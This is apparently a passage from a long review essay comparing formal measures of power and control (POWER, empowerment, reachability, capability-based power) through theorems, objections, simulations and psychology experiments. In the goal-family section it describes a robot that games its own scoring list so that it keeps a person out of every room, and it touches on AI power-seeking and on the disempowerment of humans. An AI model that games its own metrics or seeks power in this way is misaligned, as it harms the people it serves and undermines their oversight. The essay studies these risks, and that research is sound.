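Turner and his co-authors compare states across many distributions rather than defending a single one. They take a distribution, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and call the resulting distributions its orbit. State X has at least as much POWER as state Y for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, the distributions that give X strictly more POWER are at least as numerous as those that give Y strictly more.

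Suppose hall X has dependable doors to rooms 1 and 2, hall Y has one door to room 3, and only the final room matters. The table counts the rearrangements of three simple goals.

| Rewards to distribute | Rearrangements | X ahead | Y ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the middle row, X is strictly ahead in only one of three cases. This still satisfies the definition, because Y is never ahead. The definition guarantees that X is ahead or level in at least half of each orbit.

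The theorem requires a symmetry in the world. Y's feasible set must fit inside X's after some pairs of states swap names, though policies from Y that are never uniquely best can be ignored. Here, swapping rooms 1 and 3 is enough. If a goal puts Y ahead, exchanging the rewards of those two rooms puts X ahead, because X can now get what Y could get before, and Y can get no more than X could before. Exchanging the rewards again restores the original goal, so each rearrangement of the rewards that favors Y has its own partner that favors X. The rearrangements that favor Y therefore can't be a majority.

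A symmetric goal distribution, such as independent uniform goals, is the only member of its orbit, so X has at least as much POWER as Y for that distribution, and the qualifier "most" is unnecessary.

The result covers only two states at a time. Suppose three halls have one, two and three dependable doors, which lead to six different rooms with six different rewards. Across the 720 ways to assign the rewards to the rooms, the best reward reachable from the three-door hall is higher than the best from the two-door hall 60 per cent of the time, and the two-door hall's best is higher than the one-door hall's 67 per cent of the time. But all three halls rank in order of their number of doors in only a third of the assignments.

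"Most" also gives every rearrangement equal weight. Turner and his co-authors concede in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice, and they note elsewhere that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Why should every rearrangement count equally?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the goals it actually has. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't show that the first person could easily have been like that. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favor crime, without making the first person any more likely to be a criminal.

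This is a good objection to predicting behavior from a count of rearrangements. It is weaker against a measure of power, because someone who would never rob the old lady may still be able to. On the dispositional view, that ability counts as power whether or not the person would use it. But a numerical measure still needs weights for the ability to rob and the ability to help, and counting rearrangements doesn't justify making them equal.

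Tarsney proves that ignorance of the agent's goals doesn't settle the weights, even if ignorance means treating all outcomes alike. In his example, adapted here to three outcomes, an agent chooses between two kinds of influence. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, or it can raise one outcome's probability to 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please finds two of the three outcomes perfect and one worthless, so it prefers to rule out the worthless one. An agent that is hard to please values only one outcome, so it prefers to boost that one. Both descriptions treat the outcomes symmetrically, because each outcome is equally likely to be the one valued differently from the other two.

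| Measure | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, easy to please | 1 | 0.8 |
| Attainable utility, hard to please | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Attainable utility, independent uniform goals | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Average over all sets of outcomes | 0.688 | 0.65 |
| Summed reachability | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.585 | 0.214 |

The measure in the fourth row, which Tarsney considers as a natural candidate for a complete ranking, is the average of the highest probabilities the agent can give each set of outcomes. Its formula contains no goals, but it equals attainable utility when each set of outcomes is equally likely to be what the agent wants. Summed reachability likewise matches the ranking for the agent that is hard to please. Empowerment's formula also contains no goals, yet it strongly favors ruling out an outcome.

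Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived purely from first principles must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. A measure of power needn't predict choices, so a designer could rank every pair and accept that the ranking won't predict what such agents choose. The ranking would then partly depend on whether the designer had in mind agents that are easy or hard to please.

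Measured power depends less on which goals are counted as an agent approaches what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If an agent can bring about any outcome with at least 99 per cent probability, its attainable utility is within 0.01 of the maximum for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1. No other state can then score more than 0.01 higher than the agent's current state under any distribution over such goals. The choice of goals matters most for agents with partial and differing abilities, a group that includes nearly everyone whose power one might want to compare.

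Tarsney quotes a different complaint from J. Dmitri Gallow, that on some definitions it is "tautological that power would be instrumentally valuable to have". If power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then having more of it obviously helps. Tarsney replies that even his own elementary results have some content, because they imply that an agent may accept a cost or a risk to gain power.

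Higher POWER doesn't by definition make a state the better choice for most goals, either. Turner and his co-authors describe a very patient agent whose reward for each state is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. It can step to a state with a POWER of ¾ or to one with ⅔. Stepping to the state with less POWER is optimal for two thirds of goals, because going to the other is usually a detour. In any case, Gallow's complaint is about what one can infer from a definition of power. POWER is meant to measure the ability to achieve goals, so it would be odd to fault it because a high score helps with achieving them.

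*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* calls the distribution over rewards the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking, citing Tarsney and an earlier paper by Thorstad from 2024. Oberman avoids the distribution by measuring a person's losses with that person's own initial utility function. This suits his question of how much one person loses by relying on an AI adviser. As a general measure of power, it would have the odd result that someone who wants only to stay at home loses nothing when somebody else locks the front door. His dominance order does register that loss, but it leaves most pairs of states unranked.

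### Do measures without goals escape?

Another of Thorstad's objections applies to all three families of measures. He replaces the terminal state that represents shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

With k such states and the option to stay put, POWER in Dreamland is k/(k + 1) under independent uniform goals. One state gives ½, the same as ordinary shutdown. Three states give ¾, which is more than the warm lake's ⅔, and a thousand give 0.999.

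Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and his co-authors. If most goals do favor Dreamland, then designers could keep agents harmless by offering it to them. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then we can infer little about shutdown from the number of states either.

Empowerment and reachability don't use goals, but they also rank a large Dreamland above the warm lake, because Dreamland gives an agent log₂ k bits of empowerment and k reachable states. Both measures depend on a list of states instead, and someone has to decide which differences make two states distinct.

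Adding detail to the outcomes affects the measures differently depending on whether the agent controls that detail. Suppose an agent can enter the garden or the cellar with certainty. In one variation, entering the cellar triggers a coin toss and the state records the result, so "cellar, heads" and "cellar, tails" are different outcomes. In another, the agent places the coin itself, with whichever side up it likes.

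| Measure | Garden or cellar | Coin toss recorded | Agent places the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Summed reachability | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Possible reachability | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Certain reachability | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average attainable utility, independent uniform goals | 0.667 | 0.646 | 0.750 |
| Capability-based power, exponent 2, one goal per outcome | 1 | 0.58 | 1.58 |

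Recording the toss doesn't change what the agent can do, and empowerment and summed reachability correctly stay the same. This holds for any added detail that depends only on the original outcome and chance. Empowerment can't change because the detail gives no further information about the agent's action. Summed reachability stays the same because the detail splits an outcome's highest probability among several versions of that outcome, and the parts add up to the original probability.

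Attainable utility falls because the random goals now include preferences about the coin. The cellar has one random reward with heads up and another with tails up, so an agent that enters it gets the average of the two. That average is less often very high than a single random reward, which makes the cellar less useful as an alternative to the garden.

Recording more coin tosses makes this worse. With ten recorded tosses in the garden and ten in the cellar, average attainable utility is about 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of an agent with no choice. If the goals ignore the coins, it stays at 0.667. A complete physical description would record far more than ten chance details, so assigning independent random rewards to exact physical states would make most ordinary choices look almost worthless.

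Empowerment and summed reachability therefore have an advantage when the extra detail is due to chance, but they lose it when the agent controls the detail, as the last column shows. Whether the ability to place a coin heads up should count as a third of an agent's options or none of them depends on whether anyone cares which side is up. The formulas can't determine that, so whoever describes the states has to decide it beforehand by choosing whether to distinguish heads from tails.

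There is a reasonable reply for some machines. Once designers have fixed how a robot represents its surroundings, the situations it can tell apart are a matter of fact, so nobody can add a Dreamland on paper. But this doesn't help to compare two robots with different representations, or to measure the power of a person, for whom there is no agreed list of states.

The same uncertainty affects Gallow's suggestion, which Thorstad reports, that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. A description would include this loss if it distinguished what those people might have said and done, but not if it recorded only territory and machines.

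### Who chooses the goal family?

Capability-based power makes the choice of goals explicit by requiring a goal family, which is a list of the goals that count. Each goal is a set of states. Heitzig and Potham require neutrality among the listed goals, meaning that the score depends on how attainable they are, not on which ones they are. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the measure, also requires that the goals' labels not affect it.

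Even when every listed goal counts equally, the scores depend on how the goals are divided. Suppose a robot can unlock either a kitchen or a storeroom for a person. If the list is "cook a meal" and "fetch something from the storeroom", one goal is attainable either way and both choices score 0 bits. If the designer divides the second goal into one for each of three shelves, the storeroom scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and the kitchen still scores 0. Dividing "cook a meal" into breakfast, lunch and supper instead puts the kitchen ahead. The person can do the same things in all three cases. Because the formula has no weights, a designer who thinks meals matter more can express this only by listing more meal goals.

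Adding goals that nobody can attain doesn't change the sum. But the measure requires every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list, so the list must include a goal that is satisfied even by being locked in a cellar.

Besides sets of states, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals about a whole path, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee or never entering a certain room. These goals describe what people want more accurately, but they also give whoever writes the list of goals many more ways to divide one goal into several.

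Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and their co-authors remark that a system maximising such a measure can game the choice of its own goal family. They leave the analysis to a companion manuscript, but their example of the robot, the doors and the board of switches can illustrate the problem. If only the four room goals are counted, over three steps and without discounting, the person's power is 2 bits if the robot enables the doors and minus infinity if it enables the board, because the person then can't attain any of those goals.

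Now suppose the robot may add goals to the list, and it adds one for each setting of the switches. With the doors enabled, the person can attain the four room goals, and the current setting of the switches fulfils one more, so the score is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. With the board enabled, the person can attain all 64 settings, so the score is 6 bits. A robot that maximises the score would enable the board and keep the person out of every room, just as it would if it maximised empowerment.

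Designers can prevent this by fixing the list before the robot acts. That works only if the robot can't influence what goes on the list, for instance by talking to the people whose goals the designers want to record.

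## How often do the measures disagree in simulated environments?

Hand-built examples show that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do. Finding the frequency requires computing them for many situations that weren't chosen to produce disagreement. No study seems to do this for empowerment, reachability and POWER together. The closest is a simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, which in effect compares empowerment with summed reachability. Older work compares empowerment with distances in mazes and street networks.

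### Fifty thousand random states

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions, and chance decides which of five outcomes an action leads to. They drew each action's set of outcome probabilities independently, with every possible set equally likely. Each outcome is also a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal.

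For each state, the simulation calculates empowerment, goal revelation (how much the result tells an observer about the person's goal) and the attainment floor, a lower bound on goal revelation. The floor rises with capability-based power, so the two rank states in the same order. Summed reachability and average attainable utility with equally weighted indicator goals also give this order, because the simulation uses an exponent of 1. The simulation doesn't include POWER with independent uniform goals, which can rank noisy states differently.

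The random states give the person little control. On average, empowerment is 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits, while an observer would need 2.32 bits to identify the goal with certainty. The person attains their goal about 47 per cent of the time. Noise accounts for 1.687 bits, most of what the observer can't learn. Another 0.138 bits are lost because two or more goals have the same best action in a third of the states.

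Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of state pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For example, if one measure ranks three states A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The third column of the table gives the share of pairs in opposite orders, which is (1 − tau)/2 if there are no ties.

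| Measures compared | Average tau | Pairs in opposite orders | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.751 | 12% | 57.8% |
| Revelation and floor | 0.619 | 19% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.581 | 21% | Not reported |

Empowerment and summed reachability therefore contradict each other on about one pair in five.

The measures agree on the best state much more often than chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the figures in the last column to a coin flip. Choosing at random from 50 states would produce a match only 2 per cent of the time. When two measures pick different best states, the state picked by one usually still ranks near the top on the other. The state with the highest floor is on average at the 96.4th percentile for revelation, and it is in the top tenth in 88.2 per cent of environments. The state with the highest revelation is on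 average at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment.

The measures agree less in larger environments. Tau between empowerment and revelation falls from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Between revelation and the floor, it falls from 0.693 to 0.556. The numbers of outcomes and actions increased together in these runs, so the drop could come from either.

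Agreement also depends on how predictable each action's outcome is. The two figures rise from 0.754 and 0.617 to 0.809 and 0.715 when each action tends to concentrate its probability on a few outcomes, and fall to 0.746 and 0.569 when the probabilities are more even. This fits the noiseless one-step case, where all the measures must agree.

### How far the simulation generalises

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their setup favours agreement. Every outcome is something the person might want, so the setup has nothing like the board of useless switches, and no interface is miswired. They add that introducing either problem could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero.

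In another respect, the setup favours disagreement. All the states have eight noisy actions drawn from the same distribution, so one state's feasible set will rarely contain another's, and the measures can differ on almost every pair. Everyday comparisons often involve someone who has lost an option and gained nothing, such as a person before and after losing their car keys. The measures can't contradict each other about such a pair. The rate of one in five could therefore be higher or lower if the states were generated differently.

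The simulation also has only one step, so it contains no traps, delays or differences between horizons. The code is public, and a second solver gave matching empowerment values for the first 150 states. According to the paper, the language model Claude wrote the code and did the derivations, and one of the human authors directed this work.

### Mazes and box-pushing

Most comparisons over several steps use noiseless worlds in which an agent can get from any place to any other. Klyubin and colleagues made the first in their original work on empowerment, where they calculated the empowerment of each cell in a 10 × 10 maze and compared it with the average length of the shortest paths to the other cells. Over ten steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or about 23 reachable cells from the worst position and 85 from the best. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short average distances,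 and they describe the two measures as "roughly anti-correlated".

For a very patient agent, discounted reachability ranks cells in the same order as average distance does. A cell d steps away has a reachability of γᵈ, which is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)d when the discount rate γ is close to 1. The sum over all cells is therefore approximately the number of cells minus (1 − γ) times their total distance. Network researchers call the inverse of this total distance closeness centrality.

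In *On Preferred States of Agents*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv compared empowerment with closeness in much larger worlds. One was the grid with the pushable box, which they turned into a network by letting the agent try every sequence of 30 actions. Each combination of agent and box positions became one point, giving 419,121 points. They compared the two measures for different starting positions of the agent, with the box in the centre.

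The reported correlation between empowerment and closeness is very strong, but only within empowerment's horizon. Three-step empowerment is the same everywhere the agent can't reach the box in three steps, even though closeness keeps falling with distance from the box. With five or seven steps, the region of constant empowerment starts farther from the box.

Their second world was a random network of 400,000 points, in which a few points have very many connections and most have few. Here the problem was the opposite, in that nearly all points have the same empowerment over a long enough horizon, as in the maze Salge and colleagues describe.

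These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because without noise both measures depend only on the distances from a state to all the others, so we should expect them to be related. Klyubin and colleagues expected the measures to diverge if a predator entered the maze. Average distance would stay the same, but empowerment would fall near the predator, assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead.

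### Six rooms and the streets of Soho

*Empowerment and Relevant Goal Information as Alternatives to Graph-Theoretic Centrality* (Clements, 2019) compares empowerment with three kinds of centrality and gives correlation coefficients for different horizons. The three are closeness, degree (the number of neighbouring points) and betweenness (how often a point lies on the shortest path between two others). Clements used two worlds, a grid of six rooms joined by doorways and the street network of Soho in London, where he used 31 junctions from an earlier navigation study.

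The table gives Pearson correlations, which are 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

| Empowerment compared with | 1 step | 5 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, six rooms | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Closeness, six rooms | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Betweenness, six rooms | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Degree, Soho | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Closeness, Soho | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
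| Betweenness, Soho | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The 0.99 correlation is almost guaranteed, because one-step empowerment in this model is the logarithm of degree. Degree can therefore stand in for one-step empowerment, so the 0.47 in the last column means that one-step and nine-step empowerment correlate at only about 0.5 in the six rooms. Nine-step empowerment correlates more strongly with closeness, at 0.71. In this world, changing the horizon matters more than replacing long-horizon empowerment with far-sighted reachability.

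The results for Soho also depend on how one turns the city into a network. In the table, junctions are points and streets are connections. Clements also used centrality values from Space Syntax, a method of analysing cities that treats streets as points. With these values, empowerment's correlation with closeness peaks at 0.64 and drops to 0.28 at nine steps, and its correlation with betweenness is slightly negative at every horizon. Clements suggests that the betweenness values may cover the whole of London, not just the area around Soho.

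### POWER near and far

POWER shifts from local to global in much the same way. Suppose a maze has a corridor of eight cells, with a junction at one end that also opens onto three one-cell alcoves. The agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The table compares the junction with the second cell of the corridor, which is nearer the middle of the maze.

| Measure | Junction | Second corridor cell |
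|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, one step | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Empowerment, three steps | 2.81 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Discounted reachability at γ = 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| Discounted reachability at γ = 0.9 | 8.83 | 9.11 |
| POWER, discount rate near 0 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Average distance to other cells | 3.55 | 3.00 |

With independent uniform goals, a very short-sighted agent has more POWER at the junction because it can choose among five cells for its next step instead of three. In any maze, such an agent has about the same POWER at every junction with the same number of exits.

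A very patient agent walks to its favorite cell and stays there, so it loses reward only on the way. This maze has no loops, so there is just one direct route to each cell, and the agent loses the same amount of reward, on average, at every cell it passes through. As the discount rate approaches 1, POWER therefore ranks cells by their average distance to the others, and the corridor cell moves ahead. In a maze with loops, the agent can choose a route with better rewards, so POWER's ranking only approximately matches the ranking by average distance.

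All three families thus favour the junction when the horizon is short and the more central cell when it is longer. This agreement depends on the maze having no noise or traps.

Turner conjectures a direct link between empowerment and POWER. If an agent has E bits of t-step empowerment in a noiseless world, it can choose the best of 2ᴱ states at step t. The conjecture is that it can do at least this well while getting an average reward at all other steps:

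POWER ≥ average reward + (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ × (average best of 2ᴱ rewards − average reward)

Even if this is true, it does little to help rank states. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, with independent uniform goals and a discount rate of 0.9, ten-step empowerment would guarantee a POWER of at least 0.518 in the worst cell and 0.519 in the best. Empowerment differs by almost two bits between those cells, but the guaranteed minimum hardly changes because it counts the benefit of the agent's choice at only one step.

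### Empowerment and task reward in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether effective empowerment can predict how well AI agents do at tasks. Effective empowerment is a relative of empowerment based on actual behaviour, and Myers and colleagues maximised it in Overcooked.

These agents read and write text, which makes their states hard to count. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a simple count treats them as different. Song and colleagues trained a neural network on records of agents at work. Given an observation, the network had to pick out the agent's later observation from a set that also contained random alternatives. It did this both with and without the agent's action as an input, and the difference in its scores gives an estimate of how much the action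 influenced the future. Song and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect training can bias this estimate.

The method's estimates of effective empowerment correlated with direct calculations in text versions of two small games. One was a 5 × 5 grid with boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. The Spearman correlations, which compare ranks instead of raw values, ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

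Song and colleagues then made the games harder by adding boxes or disks. Effective empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum, meaning the agents exerted less of the influence open to them, and average reward fell too.

There is less evidence from more realistic tasks. Song and colleagues report rank correlations with reward of 0.39 on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, and 0.71 on τ-bench, which tests the use of software tools. With only 16 and six data points respectively, the correlations would have to be at least about 0.50 and 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The results are compatible with a real relationship, but they don't establish the strong correlation that the paper claims across its environments.

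Even a strong correlation between effective empowerment and task reward would not show that empowerment and attainable utility rank situations the same way by how much power they give an agent. Effective empowerment and task reward both depend on how well a model uses its available actions, so a more skilful model can score higher on both without having more options. Two models with the same actions available in the same environment have the same channel capacity and the same attainable utility, even if one performs better.

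## Which measure matches people's judgements of control and power?

Psychologists have tested formulas like these against what people choose and say. Some studies are about how much control people have over their surroundings, and others about which of two people has more power.

### Being ready for an unknown reward

Modirshanechi and colleagues define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. In their theory, a person chooses a state to wait in, then learns of a randomly chosen goal state and has one step to reach it. The person knows how the environment works, and no state carries a reward or a cost before the announcement.

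The best match depends on what the person wants to maximise. Once they know the goal, they will take the action most likely to reach it, so each state counts according to the highest probability that any action gives it. Someone who wants the highest expected reward should add up these probabilities, which gives summed reachability. Someone who wants the best chance of a guaranteed reward should count only the states they can reach for certain. Someone who wants the best chance that a reward is at least possible should count every state they could reach.

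Modirshanechi and his co-authors equate maximising expected reward with counting distinct actions. If no two actions share a possible result, summed reachability equals the number of actions, because each action's probabilities add up to 1. Two identical actions together add only 1, so they count as one. Two actions whose results partly overlap add between 1 and 2. For example, the two doors that each go wrong one time in ten score 1.8.

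According to their proofs, each earlier measure of control captures only one of these three ideas, and different measures capture different ones. They therefore propose "degree-ℓ empowerment", which has one free parameter, ℓ. Their conference paper describes it in words: take the reachability of each state, adjust it to emphasise certainty or possibility, and average over all states. The simplest formula that fits this description, leaving out the division by the number of states, is

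Score(s) = sum over s′ of (max over a of p(s′ | s, a))^ℓ

At ℓ = 1, this measure is summed reachability. As ℓ approaches 0, every positive probability counts almost as much as certainty, so the score approaches possible reachability. As ℓ grows, any probability below 1 counts for less, and the score approaches certain reachability. Despite its name, the measure is a form of reachability and not a channel capacity. With one goal per outcome, it is also the sum inside the logarithm of capability-based power, although Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow only exponents above 1.

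Suppose a person stands in the middle of a 3 × 3 room, and a coin will appear in one of the eight cells around them. The table compares three such rooms. The first has three actions, and each always leads to its own cell. The second has two actions, and each leads to one of three cells with equal probability. The two sets of cells don't overlap. The third has a single action that leads to any of the eight cells at random.

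| Measure | Three sure actions | Two unreliable actions | One random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reachability | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| ℓ = ¼ | 3 | 4.56 | 4.76 |
| ℓ = ½ | 3 | 3.46 | 2.83 |
| ℓ = 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ℓ = 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Certain reachability | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of collecting the coin | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

Klyubin's empowerment ranks these rooms by their number of actions. When no two actions share a possible result, you can always tell the action from the result, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. When results overlap, empowerment and the ℓ = 1 score can disagree, as they did over two certain rooms and eight uncertain ones. An older measure by Huys and Dayan, maximum outcome entropy, measures uncertainty about the result without subtracting the part due to chance. It gives the third room 3 bits,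 the highest value of the three, even though the person there has no choice.

### The gold-collecting game

To find out which version people follow, Modirshanechi and colleagues gave 71 participants a game with 12 rooms like these, which differed in the number of actions and in how many endpoints each action could have. On each of 132 trials, enough to show every pair of rooms twice, participants saw two rooms and chose the one they would rather be in for collecting gold. They knew the experimenter would then take the best available action for them, so their skill at the game didn't matter.

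The researchers compared three models of each person's choices: degree-ℓ empowerment with ℓ fitted to that person, a plain count of actions, and a general model with a separately fitted value for each of the 12 rooms.

| Best description | Participants | Share of all 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree-ℓ empowerment, ℓ below 1 (possibility) | 32 | 45% |
| Degree-ℓ empowerment, ℓ above 1 (certainty) | 18 | 25% |
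| Plain count of actions | 17 | 24% |
| A separate value for each room | 4 | 6% |

Degree-ℓ empowerment predicted the choices of the 50 people it described best with a normalised accuracy above 80 per cent. Only four people needed the general model, which is good evidence that most participants followed some simple rule. But they followed different rules, and each rule fits fewer than half of them. The lead of possibility over certainty is also uncertain. If the two preferences were equally common, about 6.5 per cent of samples of this size would still show a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18.

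None of the 50 participants had a fitted ℓ of 1, the value that maximises the expected amount of gold. A person with an ℓ of ½ would choose the two unreliable actions in the first table over the three sure ones, lowering their chance of getting the coin from 37.5 to 25 per cent. These fitted values might show that people value a wide range of possibilities for its own sake, or that they give small probabilities too much weight, as people often do when gambling. With an ℓ of ½, a chance of one in three counts as 0.58. The two explanations are hard to separate because participants said which room they preferred for collecting gold, not where they would feel more in control.

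The 17 people who counted actions may have done best. In rooms where no two actions share an endpoint, the chance of collecting the coin is exactly proportional to the number of actions, so counting them is a quick way to get the most gold. It is therefore weak evidence of whether people value actions that make no difference. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested this more directly. They expected to confirm that having a choice gives people an illusion of control, but found that choice rarely makes people feel more likely to get a better outcome unless it does improve their chances. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that functionally identical options were different.

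A low ℓ also fits poorly with what psychologists know about helplessness. At ℓ = ¼, the room with one random action scores highest of the three, although the person's actions there have no influence. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites Martin Seligman's work on "learned helplessness", which holds that people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random results or none, and that being forced to stay in them can harm mental health. It also cites a study of a control task in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. People may therefore prefer possible reachability only while they still have some real choice.

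Other evidence also favours empowerment, at least as a description of what people seek. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable and how variable an intervention's effects are, the two things that mutual information rewards. It also cites studies that link empowerment to the feeling of flow and to how adults explore a video game. But the video game study measured empowerment by whether people made objects that would help them make further objects. A count of reachable objects would reward the same behaviour, so this result can't favour empowerment over reachability.

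### The link to personality

After the game, participants filled in two surveys, one on locus of control and one on intolerance of uncertainty. People with an internal locus of control think that what happens to them depends mostly on their own actions, while those with an external one attribute more of it to luck or other people. Modirshanechi and colleagues found a few underlying patterns in the answers to 32 questions, one of which predicted log ℓ with a correlation of 0.45. People who reported a more internal locus tended to have a lower ℓ, so they cared more about possibility and less about certainty.

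This pattern explains only 11 per cent of the variation in the answers, and it was the second of four that the researchers could reliably identify. With about fifty people, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.65. The pattern also draws on both surveys, so the result isn't a simple correlation between ℓ and a locus-of-control score. Modirshanechi and his co-authors say they need more data to examine the relationship in depth.

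A longer preprint, *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, reports that the measure predicted preferences in two experiments, where participants prepared either to seek rewards or to avoid punishments. Punishments make a useful second test because being ready to avoid a bad result differs from being ready to reach a good one. In the room, two sure actions are enough to avoid any single cell, but they reach only two of the eight cells.

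### Who has more power?

In the gold game, nobody else has any interests at stake. Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, instead asked people which of two players has more power in 30 different economic games. They tested three models of these judgements:

- Relative Expected Utility compares the resources that each player can expect to end up with.
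- Relative Control over Resources compares how much control each player has over the other's resources.
- Relative Choice compares how many options each player has.

These models can easily give different answers about who has more power. Suppose Ann will receive 2 coins whatever happens, and she decides whether Ben gets 0 or 10. If both amounts are equally likely, Ben can expect 5 coins, so he has more power by expected utility. Ann has more by control over resources and by choice. In another game, Ann receives 8 coins and has nothing to decide, while Ben chooses whether to receive 1, 2 or 3. Ann has more power by expected utility and Ben has more by choice, and neither controls the other's coins.

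Across three experiments, a combination of Relative Expected Utility and Relative Choice predicted people's judgements best. People seem to consider both who will probably do well and who has more to decide. Relative Expected Utility resembles what Barry called success, which includes luck, and Relative Choice resembles a count of actions or outcomes. None of the three families of measures is a close match. Empowerment and reachability ignore how good the results are. Attainable utility for the single goal of getting coins ignores inferior options, so it gives Ben 3 in the second game whether or not he could also have chosen 1 or 2. An average over several goals would give some credit for those options, but Okoroafor and colleagues didn't test one. Their published abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it isn't clear how far behind the third model was.

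### Power over people and control of an environment

It's surprising that the best combination leaves out control over the other player, because Robert Dahl's classic 1957 definition of one person's power over another is the extent to which the first can make the second act differently than they otherwise would. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* discusses this definition alongside Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges people's welfare by the set of lives they can actually choose, and treats Sen's idea as the counterpart of the feasible set. Relative Control over Resources is closer to Dahl's idea, and Relative Choice is closer to Sen's.

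The three families of measures are also closer to Sen's, because they treat other people as part of the agent's environment. Someone with the key to an empty shed and someone with the key to an occupied prison cell can each lock or unlock one door, so each has 1 bit of empowerment and two reachable outcomes. The difference appears only if we also score the prisoner, who has 1 bit if the door is unlocked (stay or leave) and 0 if it is locked. We could therefore measure an agent's power over another person by how much the agent can change that person's score. The result would still depend on which of the three measures we used and on what would have happened otherwise.

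The results from economic games don't refute Dahl, because deciding how many coins Ben gets isn't the same as changing what Ben does. The games also can't capture the power to shape what other people want, which Steven Lukes described in 1974. When the players' goal is fixed as collecting coins, nobody can have this kind of power. Oberman's model omits it too, as he acknowledges, because the model doesn't include changes to the person's utility function.

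### What people's judgements can settle

Studies like these can show whether a formula fits the ordinary concept of control or power. If people consistently say that the player with more options but worse prospects is weaker, then a pure count of options isn't what they mean by power. But a formula that departs from ordinary usage can still be right for a technical purpose, which may require something that many people don't care about.

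*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for example, defines control as being able to "set and get goals", and requires that the goals be reliably achievable and not by chance alone. Someone who hopes to win the lottery without cheating therefore doesn't control whether they win. The 32 participants who preferred possible reachability are no reason to relax this requirement, because an operator who has to shut down a dangerous machine is better off with one switch that works than with ten that might.

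*Internality and the internalisation of failure* describes controllability as how quickly, reliably and easily people's actions bring them what they want. It adds that perceived controllability, which can differ from the objective facts, is what ultimately matters for mental health. For research on helplessness, a parameter fitted to each person's choices could be more useful than any single correct formula.

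An assistant that chooses a room for someone else has to consider both. A person with an ℓ of ½ would ask for the room with two unreliable actions, but would collect the coin less often there than in the room with three reliable ones. The experiments can measure that preference, but they can't settle whether the assistant should follow it.

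## Does any one measure have a claim to be the right one?

An example can show that a formula gives an odd answer without showing that another formula is right. Some researchers have therefore started from axioms, which are requirements that a measure of power should meet, and proved which formulas meet them. If every axiom were beyond dispute and only one formula met them all, that formula would have a strong claim to be the right measure.

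### Deriving capability-based power

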